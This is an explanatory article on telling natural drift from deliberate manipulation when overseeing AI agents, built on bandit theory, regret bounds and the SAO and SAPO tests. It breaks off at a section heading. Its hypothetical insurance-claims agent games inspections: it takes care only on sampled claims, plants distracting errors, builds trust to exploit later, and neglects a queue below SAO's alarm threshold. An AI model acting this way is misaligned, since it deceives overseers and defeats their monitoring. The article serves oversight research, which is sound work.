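# Telling natural drift from strategic manipulation when overseeing adaptive AI systems

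## What is the difference between drift and manipulation?

Drift and strategic manipulation are two explanations for a change in an AI system's results. Drift is a change over time in how outcomes come about that is not aimed at the overseer, the person or program checking the system's work. For example, the inputs may get harder, or the developer may update the model. Strategic manipulation is behaviour that the system chooses, in pursuit of an objective of its own, for its effect on what the overseer observes, believes or does. The two can leave the same record because an overseer mostly sees outcomes and seldom sees the reasons behind them. Work on telling them apart draws on statistics, game theory and, above all, the theory of bandit problems, a branch of mathematics about learning from choices when the results of the options not taken stay hidden.

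### A failure rate that doubles

Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 insurance claims a week, and an overseer inspects a random 5% of them, or 500 claims. For months, about ten of the inspected claims each week (2%) have contained a failure. Then one week the overseer finds twenty (4%).

The claims may have become harder. Suppose that 10% of claims are complicated, and that the agent fails on 11% of those and 1% of the simple ones, which gives an overall failure rate of 2%. If the share of complicated claims rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 4%, although the agent handles each kind of claim as well as before. A change in how claims are inspected can produce the same figure. The overseer, perhaps on advice to look where failures are likely, might start sampling more complicated claims, so that they make up 30% of the sample but still only 10% of the workload. The sample would then show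 a 4% failure rate, while the rate across the whole workload would still be 2%.

The developer may also have swapped in a new version of the model that is better at most things but worse at this one. Or the agent may still be learning from the overseer's feedback. If reviewers have been giving high marks to quick answers, they may have made the agent quicker and sloppier without anyone intending it.

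A manipulative agent might leave small, conspicuous errors so that the overseer spends the week on them and misses something else. The manipulation might also have happened in the earlier months. The agent may have recognised which claims were due for inspection and taken special care over them, then lost the cue when the office changed its software. In that case, 4% was its ordinary error rate all along, and the rise marks the end of the manipulation. An overseer who treats only deteriorations as suspicious would wrongly conclude that the manipulation began with the rise.

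*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar list for learning systems. It divides one step of interaction between a system and its environment into five components that can change: the starting situation, what the system observes, how its policy turns into actions, how the environment responds, and how rewards arise. In their experiments, the researchers know the source of every shift because they changed the component themselves. Outside the laboratory, they write, a change in the data may show that something in the process has changed, but identifying which component changed is a separate and open research problem. This problem exists even before anyone asks about intent, which is not one of the five components.

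### Bandit problems and regret

The multi-armed bandit problem is the usual mathematical model of an overseer who sees only part of what happens. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one of several options, called arms, in each round and collects that arm's reward. With bandit feedback, it sees only this reward. With full feedback, it sees the rewards of all the arms, as an investor can look up the stocks she did not buy. Partial feedback lies in between. For example, a shop whose customer accepts a price learns that the customer would have accepted any lower price too.

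For the overseer, each arm might be a queue of work to inspect, with a reward of 1 whenever an inspection finds a failure. In an example with five rounds, there could be two queues, car claims and household claims.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in car queue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward in household queue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Queue inspected | household | car | car | household | car | |
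| Reward seen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Inspecting car claims every time would have turned up three failures. The overseer found one. The difference, two, is the regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define it in the same way for any number of arms and rounds. If $r_{t,a}$ is the reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the arm chosen, regret after $T$ rounds is

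$$\text{regret} = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{t,a} - r_{t,a_t} \right).$$

The overseer has seen only five of the ten rewards, so cannot calculate this number. But theorists can prove that a given algorithm keeps regret small whatever the unseen rewards are. The usual goal is "sublinear" regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

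### From fixed odds to an opponent with a goal

Bandit theorists work with several kinds of environment, which form a ladder from the tamest to the most troublesome.

The stochastic environment is at the bottom. Each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An agent that has a fixed 2% chance of failing on each claim, independently of the others, is an example.

In a drifting environment the average rewards change, usually within some limit. A common measure of this change is the variation budget, which is the sum, over all pairs of neighbouring rounds, of the largest change in any arm's average reward. The step from 2% to 4% uses 0.02 of the budget. A rate that moves by one percentage point every day uses 3.65 in a year, though it may never leave a narrow band. The limit matters, as *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary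 Rewards* (2014) explains, because it prevents the rewards from being set to the most damaging values in every round.

The next, more general level is the oblivious adversary, which can be any sequence of rewards fixed before the first round. Last year's weather records would qualify. An adaptive adversary's rewards may also depend on what the player has already done. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the example of a friction cost for switching from one action to another. This cost depends on the player's previous move, so it counts as an adaptive adversary with a memory of one round. The agent that grew sloppy after its reviewers praised it would also count as an adaptive adversary.

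The difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries exists only if the player randomises. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that an adversary facing a player with a fixed rule can simulate the whole game and write down a bad sequence before it starts. An overseer who inspects every twentieth claim is following a fixed rule, so the inspections can miss every false claim even if nothing reacts to them.

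Regret becomes harder to interpret once rewards react to the player's choices, because the best single arm might have given different rewards if the player had always chosen it. Arora and colleagues show how badly this can go with a construction built around one arm that the player has some chance of choosing first. If the player starts with that arm, every arm gives a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise every arm always gives a loss of 0. All arms give the same loss in any given round, so ordinary regret is zero. Yet a player who had started with a different arm would have lost nothing, and the expected loss from the bad start grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, if the first inspection of a queue permanently put an agent on its guard, comparing queues week by week would miss the damage.

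The strategic agent, at the top of the ladder, has a goal. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (2017), each arm is a self-interested party. When the player picks an arm, the arm receives a private reward, decides how much to hand over and keeps the rest. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, study arms that hold back part of their rewards in much the same way. The 2017 paper shows that working against an adversary is not a safety guarantee. For every algorithm with low regret in the adversarial setting, there are reward distributions and an approximate equilibrium among the arms in which the player's average reward per round approaches zero. Regret can stay low because the benchmark, the best single arm, counts only what the arms chose to hand over.

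An adaptive adversary could copy any move that a strategic agent makes. But treating an agent as strategic also explains why it makes those moves, which lets overseers predict what it would do under different incentives.

### What "adversarial" means in bandit theory

In bandit theory, the word "adversary" usually means that the rewards may be arbitrary, not that an enemy is choosing them. Slivkins writes of rewards chosen *as if* by someone trying to fool the algorithm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the gains to "arbitrary (and possibly maliciously chosen)" values, then use "adversary" for whatever mechanism sets the gains. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) defines adversarial bandits as those where no assumption is made about a statistical process behind the rewards. *Online Conformal Prediction with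 Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that "the adversary" is often just a name for the environment.

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) has an adversary select the rewards in every round, and treats the stochastic model as the special case in which the adversary draws them independently at random. Its use of "adversary" therefore includes purely random processes, such as tossing a fair coin.

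Papers use the word "adversary" inconsistently. Arora and colleagues call all their adversaries strategic and possibly malicious, but a few pages later they count a switching cost as one. The mathematics allows an adversary to be malicious but doesn't require it. A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence covers those chosen maliciously along with all the others, so the proof doesn't depend on which kind occurs.

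Some algorithms, such as Bubeck and Slivkins's SAO, check whether rewards still look stochastic and change their behaviour if they don't. A failed check indicates only that the rewards are not independent draws from fixed distributions. A seasonal rise in complicated claims can trigger it as easily as a scheming agent can. The phrase "the test found adversarial behaviour" in a monitoring report is therefore accurate in the technical sense but misleading to an overseer who takes it to mean manipulation.

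### Drifting or adversarial?

Even the line between the drifting rung and the oblivious adversary is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, put the two on one scale. They measure the player against an oracle, an imaginary player who knows every arm's average reward in every round but has a limited "switch budget". With a budget of $s$, the oracle may cut the $T$ rounds into at most $s$ stretches and must stay with one arm throughout each stretch. If $\mu_{t,a}$ is the average reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, the oracle earns

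$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{t,a_t} \quad \text{over sequences } a_1,\dots,a_T \text{ with at most } s \text{ stretches.}$$

Their example has three arms and three rounds. The first arm gives a reward of 1 only in the first round, the second only in the second, and the third only in the third. The oracle earns 1 with a budget of one stretch, 2 with two, and 3 with three.

The benchmark is the best single arm when the budget is one, as in the adversarial literature, and the best arm in every round when the budget is $T$, as in the literature on drift. The rewards in the example are the same under both benchmarks. The choice of benchmark matters in practice because a player can do well against the best single arm and still fall far short of one who switches at the right moments. In the table of insurance claims, a perfectly timed overseer would have found five failures, and regret against that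 benchmark is four.

Chen and colleagues name a second difference between the two literatures. The adversarial setting allows any amount of movement, while the drifting setting requires total movement to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because otherwise no algorithm can keep up with the best arm in each round. But any sequence within that limit is allowed in both settings, and for such a sequence they differ only in their benchmark. The single step from 2% to 4% is within the limit, so two people who agree on every outcome could still call it by different names, either drift or the work of an oblivious adversary.

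They also find a sharp changeover between the two regimes. With $K$ arms, total movement $V$ and $T$ rounds, it occurs at a switch budget $s$ of $K^{-1/3}V^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, which is about 79 stretches for two arms, 10,000 rounds and a total movement of 10. Below this point, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{KsT}$, as in adversarial problems, regardless of how much the averages move. Above it, the regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and no longer depends on the switch budget. Both formulas give a regret of roughly 1,260 at the changeover in this example, before constants and logarithms.

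None of this applies to an adaptive adversary. The model assumes that the reward in a round does not depend on the player's earlier choices, so neither of the two kinds of environment the result covers responds to the overseer.

Most authors use the word "non-stationary" for drift, and they usually define it to mean that the reward distribution changes over time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows that the same bandit can be both stationary and non-stationary under this definition. In one such bandit, the first arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 in every round. For the second arm, a fair coin flip in each round sets the probability of a reward to either 0 or 1, so its reward distribution seems to keep changing. But the second arm's rewards are independent and come up half the time, so it can equally be described as having a constant reward probability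 of 0.5, which makes the bandit stationary.

The insurance claims contain the same ambiguity. The agent's chance of failure switches between 1% on simple claims and 11% on complicated ones. As long as one claim in ten is complicated and the claims arrive in random order, the record of failures is indistinguishable from that of an agent with a steady 2% chance of failure. The record changes only if the proportion of complicated claims changes.

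Liu and colleagues propose a definition of stationarity based only on rewards. A bandit is stationary if the distribution of rewards from any sequence of choices depends on which arms the player chose and not on when. They prove that if two bandits give every possible player the same distribution of experiences, they are either both stationary or both nonstationary. This is the right standard for an overseer, who has only experiences as evidence.

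This definition is strict, though. Suppose the coin toss for the second arm happens only about once in a hundred rounds. Long runs of success and failure appear, neighbouring rewards resemble each other more than distant ones do, and the bandit is now non-stationary under this definition. The same process is stationary in ordinary probability theory, because shifting the whole series in time leaves its distribution unchanged. An overseer who asks whether outcomes changed therefore has to say first whether streaks count as change.

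The dispute also affects how to score a player. In the version with a fresh toss every round, a benchmark that uses the result of each toss earns 0.9 per round on average, while no real player can average more than 0.8. Even the best possible player therefore has regret of 0.1 per round, however long the game lasts. An overseer measured against that benchmark would seem incompetent because it could not predict the tosses.

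### Three questions

The question "Is it drift or manipulation?" combines three questions that call for different evidence: whether the outcomes changed, whether they change in response to the overseer, and whether that response is aimed at the overseer. The explanations for the doubled failure rate compare as follows.

| Explanation | Did outcomes change? | Do they react to the overseer? | Is it aimed at the overseer? |
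|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | No | No |
| Harder claims | Yes | No | No |
| Model update | Yes | Not unless the overseer's findings prompted it | No |
| Changed inspection | Only in the inspected sample | No | No |
| Learning from feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate behaviour | Yes, at least in the inspected sample | Usually | Yes |

An overseer can approach the first question by comparing one period with another. For the second, the overseer has to vary something, such as the rate of inspection, and see whether outcomes change in response. The third is about what the system is trying to achieve, and evidence that it reacts is not enough to answer it. For example, a student who revises the topics that come up in tests is reacting to the examiner without deceiving anyone.

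An agent can also manipulate its overseer without reacting to what the overseer does. It might decide at the outset to do flawless work for six months, regardless of how it is inspected, in order to earn trust that it means to exploit later. This is manipulation by any reasonable definition, but the outcomes follow a fixed sequence, so varying the inspection rate during those six months would not reveal it.

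### False alarms, misses and the distance between distributions

Chance is the first explanation to check because it is the only one that arithmetic alone can rule out. If the failure rate is still 2%, a sample of 500 claims will contain twenty or more failures in about 0.3% of weeks. If the overseer had checked only 100 claims, the same doubling, from two failures to four or more, would happen by chance in about one week in seven.

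A test turns such figures into a rule for raising an alarm, and the rule can go wrong in two ways. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and a miss is a real change that raises no alarm. An overseer who sounds the alarm at twenty failures will almost never raise a false one, but will miss a true rise to 4% in 47% of weeks. Lowering the threshold to fifteen cuts misses to 10% but raises the false alarm rate to 8%, or about four false alarms a year. The choice between the thresholds depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which statistics cannot determine.

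Two measures describe how hard the job is for any rule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average evidence per observation in favour of the distribution $p$ that really produced the data over a rival $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

If the true rate is 4% and the rival is 2%, each inspected claim contributes 0.0079 on average. The contribution is small because most claims are fine under either rate and so provide almost no information. But the divergence adds up over independent observations. After 500 claims it reaches 3.97, which corresponds to odds of about 53 to 1 because the scale is logarithmic. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two rates lowers the average contribution to 0.0063 per claim.

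Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. "The alarm sounds" is an event, so the chance of a correct alarm can exceed the chance of a false one by at most this distance. The false alarm rate and the miss rate therefore add up to at least one minus the distance. With 500 claims, the distance between the distributions for failure rates of 2% and 4% is 0.82, so the two error rates add up to at least 18%, a minimum that the fifteen-failure rule achieves. With 100 claims, the distance is 0.44, and the error rates add up to at least 56% under any rule.

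Total variation distance is hard to calculate for long sequences and KL divergence is easy, so theorists often calculate KL and use it to bound total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, which Slivkins uses to prove limits on what bandit algorithms can learn, twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the KL divergence. For 100 claims, this gives an upper bound of 0.56, somewhat above the true value of 0.44. For 500 claims, the bound is above 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance can never exceed 1.

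Both measures compare distributions of data, and two explanations can produce the same distribution. Suppose the overseer records only whether each claim failed. Independent failures at a 4% rate could come from a workload with a larger share of complicated claims, or from an agent that deliberately botches 4% of its claims at random. With enough inspections, the overseer can easily tell either case from the old 2% rate, but no number of inspections can tell the two cases apart, because the distance between their distributions is zero. Recording whether each inspected claim was complicated would help, because the first explanation predicts that the share of complicated claims has tripled and the second does not.

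## How do bandit algorithms test whether rewards come from fixed distributions?

The bandit algorithm SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal), which Bubeck and Slivkins introduced in 2012, tests whether rewards come from fixed distributions while it plays. An overseer who knows the old failure rate and has a particular new one in mind can calculate how many inspections it takes to tell them apart, but a bandit algorithm has to run its test without knowing either rate in advance, and it sees only one arm's reward per round.

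SAO was designed to keep regret low rather than to detect manipulation. UCB1, a standard algorithm for stochastic rewards, has regret that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, but an adversary can make it lose a constant amount per round. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards, keeps regret to about the square root of the number of rounds, but its regret is roughly that large even when the rewards are stochastic. Algorithms with logarithmic regret are vulnerable because they commit to an arm early. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that an adversary who tampers with a number of early rounds proportional to $\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds, can make such an algorithm discard the best arm and never try it again. SAO also commits early, but it keeps sampling the arms it has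 discarded.

### Two ways to average the same rewards

SAO's test relies on calculating each arm's average reward in two ways. The plain average, $\hat H_a$, is the total reward seen from arm $a$ divided by the number of times the player chose it. The importance-weighted average, $\tilde H_a$, divides each reward by the probability with which the player was going to choose that arm, and then averages over all $t$ rounds so far, including those in which the player chose something else:

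$$\tilde H_a = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{r_{s,a}\,\mathbf{1}[a_s=a]}{p_{s,a}}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_s=a]$ is 1 if the player chose arm $a$ in round $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{s,a}$ is the probability that the player chose arm $a$ in that round. If that probability was one in ten, an observed reward counts ten times, to make up for the nine that the player probably missed.

Suppose an arm pays 0 in each of the first 100 rounds and 1 in each of the next 100, so its true average is 0.5. The player chooses it half the time in the first 100 rounds and, because it paid nothing, only one time in ten after that. The player will typically see about 50 zeros and 10 ones. The plain average is 10/60, or about 0.17, because most of the observations come from the first 100 rounds. The weighted average counts each reward of 1 as 10, because the player had a one-in-ten chance of seeing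 it, and divides the total by all 200 rounds. This gives 100/200, or 0.5.

The weighted average is right on average for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, but it is noisy. If, by ordinary luck, the player chooses the arm seven times in the second period instead of ten, the estimate drops to 0.35. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma: an adversary can easily bias the plain average, while the weighted average can have high variance when the sampling probabilities are small.

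If the arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, both averages estimate the same number and should be close. A large difference between them is therefore evidence against a fixed distribution. The averages separate only when both the arm's rewards and the player's sampling rate change. If the sampling rate is constant, the player's sample represents every period equally, so the averages stay close however much the rewards change.

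### SAO with two arms

The simplest version of SAO has two arms and three phases. In the exploration phase, the player tosses a fair coin in every round to decide which arm to choose. After a minimum number of rounds, it stops exploring as soon as

$$|\tilde H_1 - \tilde H_2| \ge \frac{24\,C}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

$C$ is a safety margin, which Bubeck and Slivkins set at $12\ln T$. The threshold falls as $t$ grows because averages over more rounds are less noisy. If the true gap between the arms is $\Delta$, exploration lasts roughly $(24C/\Delta)^2$ rounds, so halving the gap quadruples the time. If the gap between the arms' averages never crosses the threshold, the player keeps choosing by coin toss until the end, which loses little reward because the two arms' totals must then be close.

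Let $\tau_*$ be the round in which exploration stops, and let arm 1 be the arm in the lead. In the exploitation phase, the player chooses arm 2 with probability $\tau_*/(2t)$ in round $t$ and arm 1 otherwise. The probability of choosing arm 2 starts at about one half and shrinks, but never reaches zero. If exploration took 400 rounds out of 10,000, the player will return to arm 2 about 644 times in the remaining 9,600. Each reward from arm 2 is given more weight than the last, and near the end one reward stands for 50 rounds. In *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019), Bubeck summarises the strategy as playing aggressively, as if rewards were stochastic, while still sampling the bad actions often enough to make sure no adversary is hiding something there.

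After every round of exploitation, the player checks some consistency conditions. One concerns the gap between the arms:

$$\frac{8\,C}{\sqrt{\tau_*}} \;\le\; \tilde H_1 - \tilde H_2 \;\le\; \frac{40\,C}{\sqrt{\tau_*}}.$$

The estimated gap was about $24C/\sqrt{\tau_*}$ when exploration stopped, so it must stay between one third and five thirds of that value. The other conditions require the two averages for each arm to agree:

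$$|\tilde H_1 - \hat H_1| \le \frac{6\,C}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad |\tilde H_2 - \hat H_2| \le \frac{6\,C}{\sqrt{\tau_*}}.$$

The allowance for arm 1 shrinks over time, but the allowance for arm 2 stays the same because the player sees that arm less and less often and its weighted average never becomes more precise.

If any condition fails, the player abandons the stochastic assumption and starts the adversarial phase. It runs Exp3.P, a version of Exp3 that has low regret with high probability, for all the remaining rounds. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) note in *Tsallis-INF* that this switch is irreversible and that the player must know the total number of rounds in advance.

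### An alarm, round by round

The constants in the proof are too large for a small example. With a billion rounds, $C$ is about 249, and the algorithm would need about 36 million rounds of exploration to distinguish even an arm that always gives a reward from one that never does. The following trace uses $C = 0.25$ instead, which preserves the proportions of the test but would produce more false alarms than the proof allows. The trace also leaves out sampling noise, so every average equals its expected value.

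Suppose a filter has picked out doubtful insurance claims. In each round, the overseer receives one car claim and one household claim and can inspect only one. Half of the car claims and a fifth of the household claims contain failures, and finding a failure earns a reward of 1. The gap between the average rewards is therefore 0.3, and the stopping threshold, $6/\sqrt{t}$, falls to 0.3 in round 400. From then on, the overseer favours car claims, and the estimated gap has to stay between 0.1 and 0.5.

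In round 401, the failure rate for car claims drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Round | Chance of inspecting household claim | Car, plain average | Car, weighted average | Household, weighted average | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 33% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 700 | 29% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
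| 800 | 25% | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In round 801 the gap falls below 0.1 and SAO switches to Exp3.P. The two averages for car claims also diverge, but in round 800 they differ by only 0.027, about half of what the condition allows.

The alarm comes 400 rounds after the fall of four fifths. SAO tracks which queue has the larger total since the start, and car claims are still ahead at that point, with 240 failures against 160. The totals would not draw level until round 1,600. Because SAO averages over all rounds since the start, it takes longer to detect a drop the longer things have gone well. If the same drop happened in round 4,001, the alarm would sound in round 8,001, after 4,000 rounds instead of 400.

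Other changes also break the condition on the gap. If the failure rate for household claims rose to 0.8 at round 401, the alarm would come just after round 600. By then the overseer would be inspecting only one household claim in three, but each one inspected would count as three. If the failure rate for car claims rose to 0.9 instead of falling, the gap would grow past 0.5 just after round 800, triggering an alarm even though the favoured queue had only become a better place to look.

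### The attack-defense tradeoff

Bubeck and Slivkins describe the design problem as a balance between attack and defense. The algorithm attacks by exploiting stochastic rewards quickly, with few visits to the weaker arm, and defends by watching for an adversary who takes advantage of that haste. Its consistency conditions have to be loose enough for stochastic rewards to pass, even with few observations of the weaker arm, and tight enough that an adversary who passes can't do much damage. They call it "surprising and unexpected" that both are possible at once.

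The condition's limits of 8 and 40, in units of $C/\sqrt{\tau_*}$, follow from the size of the estimation errors. When rewards are stochastic, the errors in the two weighted averages almost certainly add up to no more than 8 units. An estimated gap of 24 units at the end of exploration therefore means a true gap between 16 and 32. Later estimates can also be off by up to 8 units, so they should lie between 8 and 40. With stochastic rewards, they stay within these limits for the whole game with high probability.

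An oblivious adversary might instead choose rewards that pass the test. Each weighted average still lies within 3 units of the arm's actual average so far, because weighting works for any sequence fixed in advance. A measured lead of at least 8 units therefore means an actual lead of at least 2. As long as no alarm sounds, arm 1 has the larger total, and the player was right to favor it.

The adversary has two ways left to cause regret. It can try to make the player choose arm 1 mostly in that arm's bad rounds, but then the player's plain average would fall below the weighted one, and the agreement condition limits the loss to $9C/\sqrt{t}$ per choice. It can also widen the gap between the arms, so that each visit to arm 2 adds more regret. SAO schedules these visits for a gap of a certain size, so the condition includes an upper limit on the gap. With that limit, each visit adds at most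 49 units of regret.

At the scale of the insurance example, an adversary who never sets off an alarm in 10,000 rounds can cause about 700 failures, as long as the estimates stay within their expected errors. The visits to household claims would cause about 250 failures even if the rates never changed.

Adding up these losses gives the regret bounds for two arms, where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors:

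$$\text{adversarial: } O\!\left(\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T\right), \qquad \text{stochastic: } O\!\left(\frac{\log^3 T}{\Delta}\right).$$

Both hold with probability at least $1 - 1/T$. The full version of SAO, for $K$ arms, improves the powers of the logarithm:

$$\text{adversarial: } O\!\left(\sqrt{TK}\,\log^{3/2} T\,\log K\right), \qquad \text{stochastic: } O\!\left(\frac{K}{\Delta}\log^2 T\,\log K\right),$$

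where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the best arm and the next best. Apart from logarithms, SAO matches Exp3 on adversarial rewards and UCB1 on stochastic ones without knowing which it faces. The full version drops arms one at a time, mixing exploration with exploitation. It also covers adaptive adversaries, whereas the two-arm proof covers only oblivious ones. Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution "no more (and no less) than a theoretical proof of concept", which seems fair given 36 million rounds of exploration.

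The tradeoff is worse for some tasks. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues study a player who only has to name the best arm at the end, whatever the rewards along the way. For example, a law enforcement agency might look at one target a week and decide after a year which to investigate thoroughly. They prove that, in general, no method can be as reliable as possible on stochastic rewards and still be reliable against an adversary. The size of the sacrifice depends on how the arms' gaps are spaced. In the bad case they construct, a robust method needs about $\sqrt{K/2}$ times as many rounds on stochastic rewards, or five times as many for 50 arms, again ignoring constant factors.

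### SAPO: many weak tests

SAO's stochastic regret exceeds the ideal $\log T$ because its checks require playing the weaker arm. The two-arm version returns to that arm up to about $\tau_*\log T$ times, and $\tau_*$ itself grows with $\log T$. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) reduces this regret with a successor called SAPO. Each SAPO test adds little regret but is unreliable, so the algorithm waits for many positive results before acting.

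When SAPO drops an arm, it freezes its values for the arm's average reward, $\tilde\mu$, and the estimated gap between that arm and the best one, $\tilde\Delta$. It then keeps sampling the dropped arm in phases. With $K$ arms, the first phase lasts about $1300K/\tilde\Delta^2$ rounds, and SAPO picks the dropped arm with probability $1/K$ in each round. Whenever the phase length doubles, this probability halves, so the expected number of picks per phase stays at about $1300/\tilde\Delta^2$. For two arms and a gap of 0.3, the first phase lasts about 28,900 rounds, with about 14,400 expected picks of the dropped arm.

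Within each phase, SAPO checks whether the dropped arm has been doing better than it should. The result is positive if, over some stretch of the phase, the rewards exceed what $\tilde\mu$ predicts by at least a tenth of $\tilde\Delta$ times the expected number of picks. In the example, that means an excess of about 433. Three things can then happen:

- If a phase runs its full length without a positive result, the next phase is twice as long.
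- A positive result ends the phase at once and adds one to the arm's count. The next phase is half as long, though never shorter than the first.
- When the count reaches $15\log(T/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of error, SAPO switches permanently to Exp3.P.

When the arm is stochastic, a single phase gives a false positive up to 21% of the time. When the arm's rewards have risen well above its frozen average, the test misses the excess up to 4% of the time. Neither rate improves as the game gets longer, so any one result would be a poor basis for an irreversible decision, but repeating the test fixes this. If an overseer ran 40 independent tests with a false positive rate of 21% and acted only if at least half came out positive, the overall false alarm rate would be about one in 22,000. SAPO starts a new phase after each positive result so that the results are independent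 enough for this kind of calculation.

With a billion rounds and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, the algorithm needs 622 positives to reach a verdict. In the example with a shortfall of 0.3, collecting that many would take over half a million rounds on average, even if a dropped arm whose reward had always been zero suddenly gave the maximum reward in every round.

Auer and Chiang offset the loss from this delay with what they call negative regret, the amount by which the player's earnings exceeded what the dropped arm would have earned while it was doing badly. A phase of length $L$ without a positive result adds about $\tilde\Delta L$ of negative regret, minus any excess the test may have missed. If the arm turns good in the next phase, which is twice as long, the test limits the expected loss to about $0.42\,\tilde\Delta L$, less than the negative regret already accumulated. Doubling and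 halving the phase lengths keeps the possible loss in proportion to the accumulated negative regret.

The result is a regret of order $\sum_i (\log T)/\Delta_i$ on stochastic rewards, where $\Delta_i$ is the shortfall of arm $i$ and the sum excludes the best arm. Against an adversary it is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. But the adversarial bound is for pseudo-regret, which compares expected totals. Runs in which the player does better than any fixed arm can therefore offset runs in which it misses the change and loses heavily. Auer and Chiang prove that any algorithm with so little stochastic regret carries this risk. An overseer who gets only one run may prefer SAO's checks, even though they add more regret when rewards are stochastic.

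SAPO's test of dropped arms is also one-sided. It never flags a dropped arm for getting even worse, because that can't cause regret. SAPO checks active arms for movement in both directions and switches at once if their weighted averages leave the range that earlier observations allow.

### What an alarm means

SAO and SAPO rarely raise an alarm when rewards are stochastic, so an alarm is strong evidence that the rewards are not stochastic. The alarm does not show which alternative is true.

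In the insurance example, the failure rate for car claims fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in round 401. Perhaps the icy season ended and the complicated accident claims stopped coming in. Or perhaps the AI agent handling the claims noticed that the overseer had begun to favour car claims, and started to take care over them. The table above and the alarm in round 801 would be identical in both cases, so the averages can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

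A change can set off an alarm even when there is nothing to defend against. Suppose a bad winter raises both failure rates by 0.4 in round 401, to 0.9 for car claims and 0.6 for household claims. The gap is still 0.3, so car claims remain the better queue to inspect. But the overseer inspected household claims at a higher rate before the winter than afterwards, so the plain average for that queue gives the earlier rounds too much weight and lags behind the weighted average. Around round 2,180 the difference exceeds the allowance of 0.075 and SAO switches to Exp3.P for good. Zimmert and Seldin treat cases like this as a separate category, where the averages may move but the gaps between arms stay fixed. Their algorithm adapts without an explicit test and keeps its regret logarithmic in these cases.

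Lykouris and colleagues explicitly ignore motive when they model corrupted rewards. In one of their examples, a platform that recommends restaurants receives some corrupt feedback, which may have come from competitors posting fake reviews or from construction next door temporarily putting customers off. Their model treats both as corruption and measures only the total amount, by adding up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. The guarantee is therefore the same for fake reviews and construction if they alter the rewards by the same amount.

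They also find that the analysis of SAO and SAPO fails when rewards are even slightly non-stochastic. Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, similarly object that "detect-and-switch" algorithms usually lack near-optimal guarantees for intermediate cases, such as stochastic rewards with some corruption. This matters to an overseer because real workloads are seldom perfectly stochastic. A test that runs long enough on ordinary claims will probably find some departure from fixed distributions, so a holiday season could trigger a permanent switch that gives up the benefits of the stochastic assumption.

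The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret. An agent that botches a fixed share of its claims at random produces rewards from a fixed distribution, so both algorithms will exploit or ignore it as they would any other stochastic arm. The two-arm version of SAO makes no consistency checks during exploration, so changes in that phase can go undetected.

An adversary can also go undetected under these conditions if its changes are small enough. Suppose the agent starts neglecting household claims in round 401, and their failure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Leaving out noise as before, the estimated gap never falls below 0.2, the two averages never differ by more than about 0.02, and SAO raises no alarm in 10,000 rounds. This is correct by SAO's standard, because car claims remain the better queue and the neglect causes no regret. But the neglect adds 960 failures among household claims,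 and the overseer, who inspects only about 7% of these claims after exploration, misses roughly 900 of these additional failures.

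## How much inspection does it take to notice a change?

SAO and SAPO are designed to catch changes that cause regret. An overseer who wants to detect any change quickly can use sequential change detection, the branch of statistics about spotting changes in data as the data arrive. Its central result relates the detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm, to the KL divergence between the new distribution of results and the old one.

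### Adding up the evidence

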